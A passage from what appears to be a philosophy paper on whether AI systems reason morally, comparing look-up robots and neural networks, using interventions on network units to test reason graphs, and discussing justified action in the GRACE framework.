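The look-up robot is the strongest case against the conduct view. The good agent's reasons explain the verdicts in the table, but they aren't the robot's reasons, just as an author's reasons don't belong to the book. However, such a robot is possible only in a tiny world. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 words, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A language model that responds well to a wide range of new messages can't be working from a complete table. It may still rely on cruder shortcuts, such as a habit of restraint, so good conduct in an open-ended setting is some evidence of its reasons but not proof.

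The taught robot meets the causal view's standard for moral reasoning because its rules produce its decisions, regardless of where those rules came from, but it doesn't meet the demanding view's standard because it cannot go beyond them.

The missing labels do not matter for the spread-out network. Its sum unit has the activation D + B and its difference unit has D − B, so the network's total equals 3D − 2B, the same as for the earlier robot with one neuron for each fact. Researchers who tested its units one at a time would probably miss this equivalence. In the dilemma, the sum unit is at 2 and the difference unit is at 0, so the total is 1. Switching off the sum unit stops the rescue and switching off the difference unit changes nothing, but neither result identifies a reason.

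But if researchers change both units together, to the values they would have if nobody were drowning (1 and −1), the total falls to −2 and the network waits. Changing them to the values for an empty bridge (1 and 1) raises the total to 3. These joint changes show that the two facts push the total in opposite directions and that the drowning person counts for more. The causal view has no reason to treat this network differently from one with labelled units. Arpaly and Markovits need not treat it differently either, since Huck did not think of his reasons as moral. Sliwa's account requires the agent to know that the action is right, but a network could also spread this knowledge over many units.

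### Whether the graph is only a description

A sceptic may say that the graph exists only in the researcher's description. Researchers choose the facts, name the nodes and draw the arrows, and several structures usually fit the agent's decisions equally well. They could also draw a reason graph for the look-up robot that would predict its every decision correctly.

This objection is hard to answer if the interpreter has only behaviour to go on, as Davidson's does. Chalmers contrasts Davidson with David Lewis, whose version of radical interpretation starts from all the physical facts about a person. Such an interpreter could open the look-up robot and find the table. Researchers can test for the difference by intervening. In the spread-out network, they can change the state for "someone is drowning", leave the state for the bridge alone, and get the decision the graph predicts. The look-up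 robot has no such state to change. The graph therefore describes something the network uses, but it only fits the look-up robot's results. As with causal abstraction, this reply holds only if the mapping between graph and network is too simple to perform the computation credited to the network.

Interventions are worse at showing what a state represents. If every drowning person in the test scenes splashed, a state that represented splashing would pass the same swap tests as one that represented drowning.

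They also have trouble showing why a fact matters to the agent. Many reinforcement learning agents choose a move by estimating how much reward it will bring. A researcher could leave the state for the drowning person unchanged and lower the estimated reward for a rescue. If the robot then abandoned the person, it might have cared only about the reward, like the rescuer at the burning house. But the estimate might instead measure how strongly the robot favours the rescue, and a devoted rescuer would also walk away if their concern were reduced. Both interpretations predict the same result, so this experiment cannot decide between them.

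Interventions can show that an agent uses an extracted structure, as the causal view requires, so a sceptic who claims that every graph is only a description is wrong. Tests on unfamiliar cases can also provide evidence of understanding. But these experiments cannot show that using the structure is enough for moral reasoning, because that depends on what moral reasoning is, which is disputed.

### Justified actions without a moral agent

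Engineers may not need to settle that disagreement. Baum and colleagues aim for justified actions, and their distinction between internal and external justification applies however we classify the agent. Suppose a judge taught the robot not to rescue trespassers. Leaving a trespasser to drown would then be justified internally, by the reasons the robot has, but not externally, by the reasons there are. A rescue by the look-up robot is externally justified, but it is doubtful whether the robot has any reasons that could justify it internally. Baum and colleagues' ideal is an agent that has all the relevant reasons, so that its actions are justified in both ways.

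What it takes for an agent to "have" a reason is still part of the philosophical question. Baum and colleagues' robot counts as having a reason if its theory contains a rule and it observes the fact in the rule's premise. Someone who thinks having a reason requires understanding it would say the robot's actions merely conform to reasons that its judge has.

Jahn and colleagues deal with this by taking an "as-if" approach to moral agency. They design GRACE as if the agent inside it had to answer to moral reasons, without taking a position on what moral agency consists in or whether the agent has it. Chalmers similarly uses generalised attitudes to avoid disputes about minds, but he claims more, because his attitudes are supposed to be states of the system.

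The approach still gives people much of what they want from reasons. Knoks and Slavkovik remark that someone who serves us a vegan lunch can say that it seemed right to them, but that we would be less ready to accept that answer from a machine. The explanation that an action maximised the reward is even less informative. In GRACE, the inference from facts to obligations is an explicit justification, which people can inspect and dispute without deciding whether the machine believes it.

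This works because GRACE uses the graph to restrict what the agent may do. If the graph is instead extracted from an ordinary network, one can still leave open whether the network is a moral agent, but one has to establish that the graph is faithful. An unfaithful graph would justify decisions that the network made on other grounds. The as-if approach also affects who has to answer for a mistake. If a robot follows a bad rule and pushes someone into the water, the rule can be found in the graph, and the person who was pushed can complain to the people who taught the robot that rule.
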